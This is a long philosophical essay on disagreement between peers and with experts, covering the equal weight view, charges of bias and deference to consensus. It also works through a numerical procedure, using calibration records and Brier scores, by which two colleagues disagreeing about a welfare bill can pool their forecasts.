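One question about disagreement is whether people should treat their own opinions as they would an instrument's readings. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, Roger White (2009) explains that treating people as thermometers means using their beliefs as more or less reliable signs of the facts. Someone who treated both themselves and others this way apparently couldn't trust their own convictions over another person's without already having some reason to think themselves more reliable. White uses probability to suggest that this predicament may be less bad than it seems.

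Roush goes further and argues that treating both people as thermometers doesn't imply the equal weight view. Suppose two doctors each read scans correctly 90% of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike, and their mistakes are independent. They check a scan for a disease that 2% of such patients have, and only one of them sees it. A positive reading multiplies the odds of disease by 9 and a negative one divides them by 9, so the readings cancel and the chance of disease goes back to 2%. The doctor who saw the disease should therefore yield almost completely, even though both readings counted equally.

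Two equally reliable people who disagree therefore shouldn't always settle on the midpoint between their views. How far each should move also depends on how likely the claim was before either of them judged it, and on whether their mistakes are independent. Elga's rule gives the same answer if the circumstances of the dispute include which doctor diagnosed the disease, but not if the doctors know only that they disagree.

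### Whether equal weight undermines itself

*Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* points out that able philosophers, including Kelly, reject the equal weight view. Anyone who accepts the view and regards these critics as peers seems bound to become unsure of it. A defender can hardly reply that the arguments for equal weight are so good that philosophers who resist them must have a blind spot on this subject, because that would mean judging the critics by the arguments in dispute, which the independence requirement forbids.

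Bogardus (2009) answers the charge by distinguishing what we know from reports from what we know by direct acquaintance. He uses the same distinction to explain why people need not give absurd answers equal weight. The answer is risky because Kelly could equally claim to see directly that equal weight is false. Christensen said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he is much less confident of his view than he would be if all the excellent philosophers in the field shared it, but joked that he suspected he was "a bit more confident" than the view allows.

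The charge of self-defeat doesn't show that the equal weight view is false, because a true rule could require people to doubt it when enough good judges reject it. But nobody can consistently be certain of the view while those judges remain unconvinced, which leaves people with some credence in rules that would have them yield less.

### Calling an opponent biased

The independence requirement lets people discount an opponent who is biased, so they can avoid yielding by finding a bias in the opponent. Nathan Ballantyne calls this "debunking" in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015). One of his examples is the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued about politics with his colleague Robert Nozick for years and eventually decided that Nozick's emotions kept him from seeing certain things. Ballantyne examines four ways of supporting a charge of bias.

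- **"I'm right, so they must be biased."** This would let people dismiss anyone, including those they know to be better judges.
- **"The evidence leaves no room for doubt."** This may work against members of the Flat Earth Society, but few disputes are so clear.
- **"They have something that tends to bias people."** A father rates his son's playing above another child's. This is often a good reason, unless something offsets the bias, such as the father's training as a contest judge.
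- **"One of us must be biased, and I'm not."** The philosopher Richard Fumerton frankly says that he has more self-knowledge than many academics and can therefore partly discount their disagreement.

Ballantyne argues that the blind spot research undermines the last two in most disputes that matter. People who know about the blind spot have reason to distrust their own judgment that they are unbiased, and they need some outside check before they can trust it again. They also sometimes expect more bias in others than there is.

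His conclusion requires only that people's ratings of their own bias are a poor guide to how biased they are, whatever causes the blind spot. There is some evidence for this, though it is rough. Both sides may well be biased, but the argument takes away an excuse for ignoring the other person, so people should yield more often than they would like. A charge of bias can still succeed if it rests on something outsiders could check, such as who paid for a study or how a person's past claims turned out.

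Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, defends part of what Ballantyne attacks. He argues that rationality often requires people to believe that those who disagree with them are biased, even if they know nothing about those people's psychology. He starts from the premise, which is hard to dispute, that anyone who believes a claim is committed to thinking that people who deny it are mistaken. According to a review in Public Discourse (2023), Kelly describes a religious student who believes his own faith's doctrines but won't say that people with incompatible beliefs are wrong, and calls this position "rationally unstable".

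Kelly gets from "mistaken" to "biased" by defining bias as a systematic departure from some norm, which here is the truth. Someone whose errors on a subject all lean the same way is therefore biased, perhaps through no fault of their own, but a single mistake would not be enough. *Bias*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that beliefs should follow the evidence and that truth isn't a norm of this kind. People misled by bad evidence would then be wrong without being biased. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against Kelly's idea that "bias" has a sense that carries no criticism. If Berker is right, calling opponents biased always criticizes them, and one's own belief is weak grounds for doing that.

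The safest part of Kelly's argument justifies doubting an opposing belief somewhat more than one's own. If the supporter of the welfare bill is 75% sure that it will raise employment, they should be 75% sure that a colleague who denies this is wrong. The colleague should be as sure that the supporter is wrong as they are of their own view, so neither is applying a double standard. But the 75% must already take the disagreement into account. If learning of the colleague's view should have lowered it to 55%, the supporter should be only 55% sure that the colleague is wrong. The supporter's judgement that the colleague is wrong follows from their belief about the bill, so it can't also be a reason for keeping that belief. It also doesn't show that the colleague is dishonest, careless or likely to be wrong next time.

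### General deference to experts

Much of this literature concerns disagreement between two people, but a person who thinks for themselves often disagrees with a whole field of experts and must decide how far to defer as a general policy. *Are Disagreements Honest?*, by the economist Robin Hanson and a colleague, reviews theory showing that honest truth-seekers who start from the same prior probabilities should not knowingly disagree. People often do, and the paper suggests that one reason is that each person starts out believing they reason better than others.

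Gregory Lewis, a doctor and researcher, uses arguments of this kind in his 2017 essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* to conclude that people should usually pay hardly any attention to which view they find most persuasive. They should instead adopt something close to an idealised consensus of experts. In his strongest argument, he treats each mind as an instrument for measuring how likely a claim is, so one more amateur reading should barely move an average that already includes many better ones. He adds that the experts have usually seen the amateur's arguments already, so those arguments shouldn't be counted again. He thinks people can still work out their own view and share it, as long as they keep it separate from the credence they act on.

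Lewis also argues that people who reject an expert consensus nearly always have a story about why the experts went wrong. Cranks have such stories too, so having one is poor evidence of being a justified exception.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this policy in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017. He thinks how far to trust a consensus depends on whether anybody gains by correcting it. An amateur shouldn't expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by trading until it is right. But people who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money couldn't profit by fixing its policy, and its officials lost little by being wrong. Yudkowsky sided with economists who criticised the bank, and regards the growth that followed its change of policy as evidence for their view. He also reports that he filled his home with far more lamps than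 the standard treatment for winter depression uses, after finding no study that had tried this, and that it helped his wife.

He thinks an amateur will seldom invent a better theory than the experts have, but can more often tell which of two disagreeing groups of experts is right. He advises people to find out how good they are at this by making predictions and testing them. Someone who always defers never learns where they could trust their judgment.

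Yudkowsky chose his examples after they seemed to go well, and a crank could collect a few successes too. Lewis, however, has to decide who counts as an expert and how much weight to give each one's opinion, which takes some independent judgment. Elga says he has no substantive answer to the question of how to do this. Counting how many people hold each view won't settle the matter. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Students who take a view from their teachers add little evidence to what the teachers thought. The forum post *Navigating disagreement* argues that agreement is "not magic" and helps only where one can explain why it would.

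A person could learn how much to defer to experts by recording their own probability and the experts' on many questions before the answers are known. The record would have to include every question on which the two differ, not just the memorable ones. Among the claims to which the person gave 70% and the experts 40%, the share that comes true shows which mixture of the two opinions would have had the best Brier score.

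| Share of these claims that came true | Best weight on one's own opinion |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0 |
| 45% | One-sixth |
| 55% | One-half |
| 70% | 1 |

Lewis's policy predicts that nearly everyone who keeps such a record will find a weight close to zero. To test Yudkowsky's, people would also have to name in advance the fields where they think experts have little reason to get things right. If he is correct, their weights should be clearly higher in those fields. Few people have enough data for either test, since even a hundred such claims would determine the weight only to within about a third in either direction.

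Forecasting records partly support both sides. In the existential risk tournament, the median forecast was far more accurate than a typical participant's own, which supports Lewis. On AI, however, an amateur who trusted the technical trends, as Kokotajlo did, would have forecast more accurately than the consensus, though many who trusted other theories of their own would not have.

Ann can't use a track record to decide whether to defer to Beth, or to moral philosophers, on whether abortion is wrong. She can score her predictions about the effects of a new law, and that may show how far to trust her own judgment of the facts. But on the moral question, she has only the arguments and other people's judgments of them. Elga and Kelly disagree about how much those judgments should count.

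## A worked procedure for applying one standard to oneself and others

The two colleagues who disagreed about the welfare reform bill can settle part of their dispute with numbers. Suppose the supporter thinks it 90% likely that employment among claimants will rise within two years, and the colleague thinks it 40% likely. Suppose also that 70% of the claims the supporter rated 90% likely in the past came true, as did 45% of those the colleague rated 40% likely. If the supporter replaces both estimates with these success rates and averages them, the result is about 58%. If the supporter instead starts from their uncorrected 90% and moves only 0.3 of the way towards the colleague's corrected 45%, the result is about 77%. People in the advice experiments typically moved about that far.

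### Writing down the question and the probabilities

The two need a question whose answer they can check later. Nobody could be certain that the bill had raised employment, because employment might have risen anyway as the economy grew. They could ask instead whether, according to official figures, the share of claimants in work will be at least two percentage points higher two years after the law takes effect than on the day it passed. They should also name the agency whose figures they will use, and decide what to do if it stops publishing them. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes that many historical long-range forecasts are too imprecise to assess, and that the data needed to check a precise forecast may become unreliable before anyone can use them.

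Each then writes down a probability before hearing the other's. This keeps the two figures independent and records what each person believed at the time, so neither has to rely on memory later. However, people who have already formed an estimate tend to give other people's too little weight. The colleagues can reduce this bias by agreeing beforehand how to combine the figures, so that the weights don't depend on how convincing each person finds their own number.

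They can still talk before settling on a final figure. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the Delphi method, in which experts give their assessments and reasons, see everyone else's, and revise over several rounds. Colson and Cooke warn that methods based on group interaction may fail to overcome bad group dynamics, which is another reason to keep the first figures.

### Swapping the names

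When the supporter hears "40%", objections will come to mind. To test each one, the supporter can replace the colleague's name with their own and ask whether the objection would also count against their own argument.

The blogger Scott Alexander calls the fault that this test detects an "isolated demand for rigor" (*Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, Slate Star Codex, 2014). He imagines the philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle rustler who argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cattle he is taking are not the ones the rancher bought. But when Heraclitus wants to withdraw his money from the bank, he goes back to the ordinary view of identity.

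Alexander's other main example is a science official who dislikes the minimum wage. The official rejects a favourable study because its threshold for statistical significance is too lax, then a stricter study because it isn't a randomised trial, then a randomised trial because similar trials may have gone unpublished. The official then accepts a statistically insignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants as proof that the minimum wage does harm. Each objection is reasonable on its own, so the fault appears only when someone asks the same questions about the restaurant evidence.

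Alexander words his test as a question about the person one is arguing with, so a reader could easily use it only on other people. The supporter should start by applying it to their own objections.

| The supporter's objection to the colleague's 40% | With the names swapped | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "They dislike the bill, so they want it to fail." | The supporter likes the bill and wants it to succeed. | Leave it to the records, which include past errors of this kind |
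| "They are relying on a trial scheme that had no comparison group." | The supporter is relying on two such schemes. | Count it against both |
| "They haven't read the evaluation of a similar law abroad." | The supporter has read it. | Keep it, but send them the evaluation and let them revise |
| "Anyone can see that the bill will work." | The colleague thinks anyone can see that it won't. | Drop it |

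Counting an objection against both people can change the answer a lot. If schemes without a comparison group are worthless as evidence, the supporter has little reason left to be 90% confident and should move towards the share of similar reforms after which employment rose. Likewise, Alexander points out that if Heraclitus applied his own argument fairly, it would stop him from owning cattle too.

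A past case can serve as a control. Alexander says that if he had known nothing about probability, he would have tested a Bayesian argument for the Gospels by checking whether it worked equally well for Mormonism. The supporter could apply their argument for this bill to an earlier reform they opposed. If that reform's trial schemes also went well but left them unimpressed at the time, they need to explain why the same kind of evidence persuades them now.

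The test allows people to find some claims more plausible than others. As the Bayesian calculation on the death penalty showed, people can reasonably be more suspicious of a result they didn't expect. The test also can't show how far the supporter should change their view, so the procedure needs the two records.

### Correcting both figures

The correction uses Roush's rule, which replaces a stated probability with the rate at which similar claims have come true. Roush suggests calling it the "Reverse Golden Rule", because it has us treat our own beliefs as we would naturally treat somebody else's. The supporter's 90% becomes 70%, and the colleague's 40% becomes 45%. The second correction favours the supporter's side, but an even-handed supporter would have made it just as readily if it had gone the other way.

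But the supporter can't treat every 90% they state as 70%. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that if the original numbers obey the laws of probability, a fixed correction that depends only on the number will break those laws. Suppose the supporter divides the possible changes in employment into ten ranges and gives each a 10% chance. If every 90% should be 70%, then every 10% should be 30%, and the ten chances would add up to 300%.

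The problem goes away if the correction depends on the kind of claim. Kadane and Fischhoff give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts rain too often. The forecaster's 80% for rain could be corrected to 70%, and the 20% for no rain to 30%. The supporter's record should therefore consist of one kind of claim, such as "this policy, which I favour, will have the intended effect".

The supporter should also have made those claims under similar conditions. Kadane and Fischhoff note that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a correction based on an easy quiz could push a hard policy forecast the wrong way. They prefer giving people prompt, clear feedback so that they state well-calibrated probabilities in the first place.

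### Pooling the two

The average of 70% and 45% is 57.5%. Equal weights are right if neither person has been more accurate on the same questions. If one had been, the formula for the best weight would give that person's figure more weight. The supporter's original reasons don't justify giving their figure extra weight because, as Roush points out, those reasons already went into the 90%.

The table compares five ways the supporter could reach a final figure, on the assumption that 57.5% is the right probability. Lower Brier scores are better.

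| What the supporter does | Final probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects both figures and averages them | 57.5% | 0.244 |
| Averages the uncorrected figures | 65% | 0.250 |
| Corrects their own figure and ignores the colleague | 70% | 0.260 |
| Keeps 90% and gives the colleague's 45% a weight of 0.3 | 76.5% | 0.280 |
| Keeps 90% and ignores the colleague | 90% | 0.350 |

Uneven treatment makes the supporter's estimate 19 points too high. Of these, 14 come from leaving their own figure uncorrected and 5 from giving the colleague's too little weight. Averaging the two original figures removes most of the error, even when neither person's track record is known.

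If the colleague is equally uneven, they keep 40% as their starting point, move 0.3 of the way towards the supporter's corrected 70%, and end at 49%. The two would still be 27.5 points apart after sharing everything they know about each other's reliability, even though each could say that they had listened and moved towards the other.

The assumption that 57.5% is right needs some defence. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) shows that knowing that several forecasters are calibrated narrows down the right combined probability but often doesn't determine it. That probability also depends on how often such claims are true to begin with and how much the two people's evidence overlaps.

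Suppose the colleagues have entirely separate evidence. If employment rose after 50% of comparable reforms, Bayes' rule combines their corrected figures into 66%. If it rose after only 30%, both colleagues have evidence that this bill is more promising than most, and the combined figure is 82%. If it rose after 70%, the combined figure is 45%. The simple average matches the combined figure when the rate is about 59%.

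The even treatment scores better than the uneven one whenever the right answer is below 67%. With a 30% rate, the supporter's 77% would be closer to the right answer, but the supporter would have reached it without considering that rate. The two should therefore look up what happened after comparable reforms before they combine their figures. If they have mostly read the same reports, they should stay close to the average, because multiplying their evidence together would count the shared part twice.

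With larger groups, averaging tends to produce figures that are too close to 50%. According to *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, this happens when people hold different pieces of information, even if each person is well calibrated, and moving the average further from 50% usually makes it more accurate. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the research, says the correction can come before or after averaging. A pair who often forecast together could therefore keep a record of their averages and correct those too.

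*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many ways of combining forecasts on three datasets. Most beat the simple average and the median, but most were about as accurate as one another, so two people probably lose little by choosing a simple one.

### Recording, scoring and sample size

The supporter records their first figure, the colleague's first figure and the combined one, then scores all three once the outcome is known. If employment rises by the agreed amount, the 90% scores 0.01, the combined 57.5% scores 0.18 and the 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.81, 0.33 and 0.16. The combined figure comes second either way, so one of the original figures will always look best after a single outcome.

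The procedure's benefit becomes clear only over many questions. On questions like this one, the even treatment is better by 0.036 on average, but the difference on a single question varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. It would take about 110 independent questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

Fewer resolved forecasts are enough to show that someone's "90%" is too high, but it takes many to show by how much.

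| Claims given 90% that came true | Chance that a calibrated forecaster would do this badly or worse | True rates compatible with the record (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 7% | 40–89% |
| 14 of 20 | 1% | 48–86% |
| 35 of 50 | Less than 1 in 10,000 | 56–81% |
| 70 of 100 | Less than 1 in a million | 60–78% |

Colson and Cooke make the first calculation for experts who give ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. A well-calibrated expert has a 1% chance of missing four or more times in ten, and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. They use these figures only to measure how well an expert's probabilities fit the results, not to accept or reject experts.

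All these figures assume independent claims. Ten forecasts that failed because of one recession are little more informative than one failure.

Someone with a short record can make part of the correction, for example by adding ten imaginary claims to the record, nine of them true. A record of 7 in 10 then becomes 16 in 20, or 80%, while 70 in 100 becomes 79 in 110, or 72%. The choice of ten is arbitrary, but the supporter must add the same number of claims to the colleague's record as to their own, and the share of the colleague's added claims that are true must match the rate the colleague stated.

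By this standard, the colleague's correction from 40% to 45% has weak support. A perfectly calibrated person who gave 40% to a hundred claims would see 45 or more of them come true about 18% of the time, and establishing a five-point error with reasonable confidence would take about 400 claims. Skipping the correction would make the combined figure 55% and worsen the expected score by less than 0.001, so the colleagues needn't argue about it.

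They should also decide in advance when to review their records. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) explains that the usual tests assume a sample size fixed beforehand. A forecaster who plans to check after a year, but notices a bias after six months and tests for it then, can't take the result at face value. A calibrated person who examined five separate batches of ten claims, all made at 90% confidence, would have about a 30% chance of finding three or more misses in at least one batch. The supporter could make almost any colleague look overconfident by checking their record only after a bad month.

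### How the procedure goes wrong

The most obvious failure is correcting only the other person. The supporter might blame the colleague's past misses on poor judgement but their own on bad luck. Two signs of this are a large gap that remains after the two exchange figures, and a log in which the supporter's final figure is nearly always close to their first. Over many questions with a colleague of similar skill, the supporter's average move should be about half the gap between the two corrected figures.

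People can also correct both figures but choose a flattering set of past cases for themselves. Suppose 21 of the supporter's 30 policy claims made with 90% confidence came true, as did 64 of 70 claims about sport and the weather. Counting all 100 claims raises the supporter's rate from 70% to 85% and the combined figure to 65%. Roush recommends using the most specific set of cases that the person has data for and has reason to think relevant.

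Narrower categories also make it easier to find a flattering record by chance, though. If the supporter's claims at 90% confidence come true 70% of the time, and they sort 30 of them into six groups of five, there is a two-in-three chance that at least one group will have a perfect record. "I am always right about schemes that local councils run" may come from such a search. The supporter can guard against this by choosing the set before counting the results, and by using the same kind of set for the colleague. A set with only a handful of cases is a warning sign.

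Hedging is a different response to a bad record. A supporter who used to say 90% may start saying 50% about everything, including claims that come true 70% of the time. On those claims, 50% scores no better than 90% did. The hedging is easy to notice because far more than half of the claims they now give 50% will come true.

A more careful hedger can pass a calibration check, for example by forecasting the long-run frequency of rain every morning. *Calibeating* (2022) describes a proof by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the weather does, so passing the check takes no expertise. To detect this kind of hedging, we can compare the person's Brier score with the score they would have got by always giving the average rate. If the two are about equal, their probabilities have almost no resolution, meaning they barely distinguish the cases where the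 event happens from those where it doesn't.

A hedger's figures stay near 50% whether people agree or not. The combined 58% is near 50% only because two people with decent records disagree, so it isn't hedging in this sense. If both had said 90% and had the supporter's record, the average would have been 70%.

Finally, some people never stop doubting. After moving from 90% to 70%, the supporter may wonder whether 70% is also too high, then doubt the next figure. Roush's remedy is to ask what evidence a second correction would need. It would have to come from claims that the supporter first held at 90% and then corrected to 70%, and on the day of the first correction there are none. Each further correction needs a narrower set of cases, so the evidence soon runs out, and the doubting should stop then. The sign of this failure is a probability that keeps changing when nobody has added to the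 record or learned anything new about the bill.

### When there is no record

Many people have never written down a probability, so the two colleagues may have no record to use for correcting their judgments. Colson and Cooke describe a substitute that Cooke and two co-authors proposed in 1988. Besides the main question, experts answer "calibration questions" from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts don't. For each question, the experts give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

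The organisers multiply a score for how well these figures fit the true answers by a score for how narrow the ranges are. Accuracy matters more, because accuracy scores within a group often differ by factors of thousands, while narrowness scores differ by a factor of about three. Experts therefore can't make up for poor accuracy by giving very narrow ranges. Those below a certain accuracy get no weight.

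The two colleagues could ask a neutral acquaintance to choose twenty figures from published evaluations of past reforms. General knowledge questions would not be suitable. People who estimate the effects of past reforms well may still misjudge a new one.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports a quicker option, a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy on a wide variety of events. It could show which colleague is probably the better forecaster, but not how far to trust the supporter's 90%. A third of the superforecasters who took it did not score above the 75th percentile.

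If the colleagues have time for neither, they should make the same assumption about both people's accuracy. Events that Tetlock's experts called certain or nearly certain failed to happen about a quarter of the time. The supporter could assume they are no better than those experts and treat their own 90% as at most 75%. The colleague's 40% needs little correction because it isn't a strong claim. The average is then about 58% again, by coincidence. If only the supporter has a record, they shouldn't count the colleague's lack of one as evidence of poor judgement, because the colleague could just as easily have forecast well without anyone recording it.

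### When the answer is decades away or will never come

The colleagues may really want to know how much the bill would change the number of claimants in work, and no statistic will settle that. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to score such questions. They recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into independent groups, and reward each forecaster for predicting the other group's median forecast.

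In the first study, people were randomly assigned to this method, to ordinary scoring against outcomes, or to a control group with no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the control group. In the second study, highly accurate forecasters estimated how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and converged on a ranking of the policies.

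Karger and colleagues admit that forecasters can game the method. If everyone expects everyone else to answer zero, they can all answer zero and win the prize. A forecaster who thinks the other group shares a mistaken belief, or hasn't seen an important article, does better by leaving out what they know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But the score measures agreement with other good forecasters, so it can't reveal an error that they all make.

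Two people can't form independent panels, but each can write down a guess at the other's probability before hearing it. The smaller the error, the better they understand the view they are rejecting. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

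Those people also gave extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the next few years. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that people look for evidence that suits them when feedback is less likely to embarrass them. It could also mean that the forecasters sincerely think the danger lies decades away.

For such questions, short-run records are a poor basis for unequal weights, since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between accuracy on early questions and views about long-term risk. Equal weights are therefore the fairest default. However, specialists may have an advantage on some long-range questions. Tetlock, Karvetski and others (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, studied forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear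 weapons, though not on everything. The colleagues could therefore look for slow-moving quantities in their own field, where knowledge may still help.

They can also agree on signs to look for along the way. Suppose both now think there is a 58% chance that the bill will reduce poverty over thirty years. They agree that employment among claimants has a 70% chance of rising in the first three years if the bill is going to reduce poverty, and a 40% chance if it isn't. A rise would then take them to about 70%, and no rise would take them to about 40%. The colleagues should settle these figures before the three years are up, because afterwards each will find it easy to explain why the result was what they had expected.

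The colleagues can't score their views on whether the bill is fair, but they can still swap the names. If the supporter says it is fair to make claimants accept any job because taxpayers pay for their benefits, the supporter can ask whether they would accept the same reasoning about a subsidy they receive.
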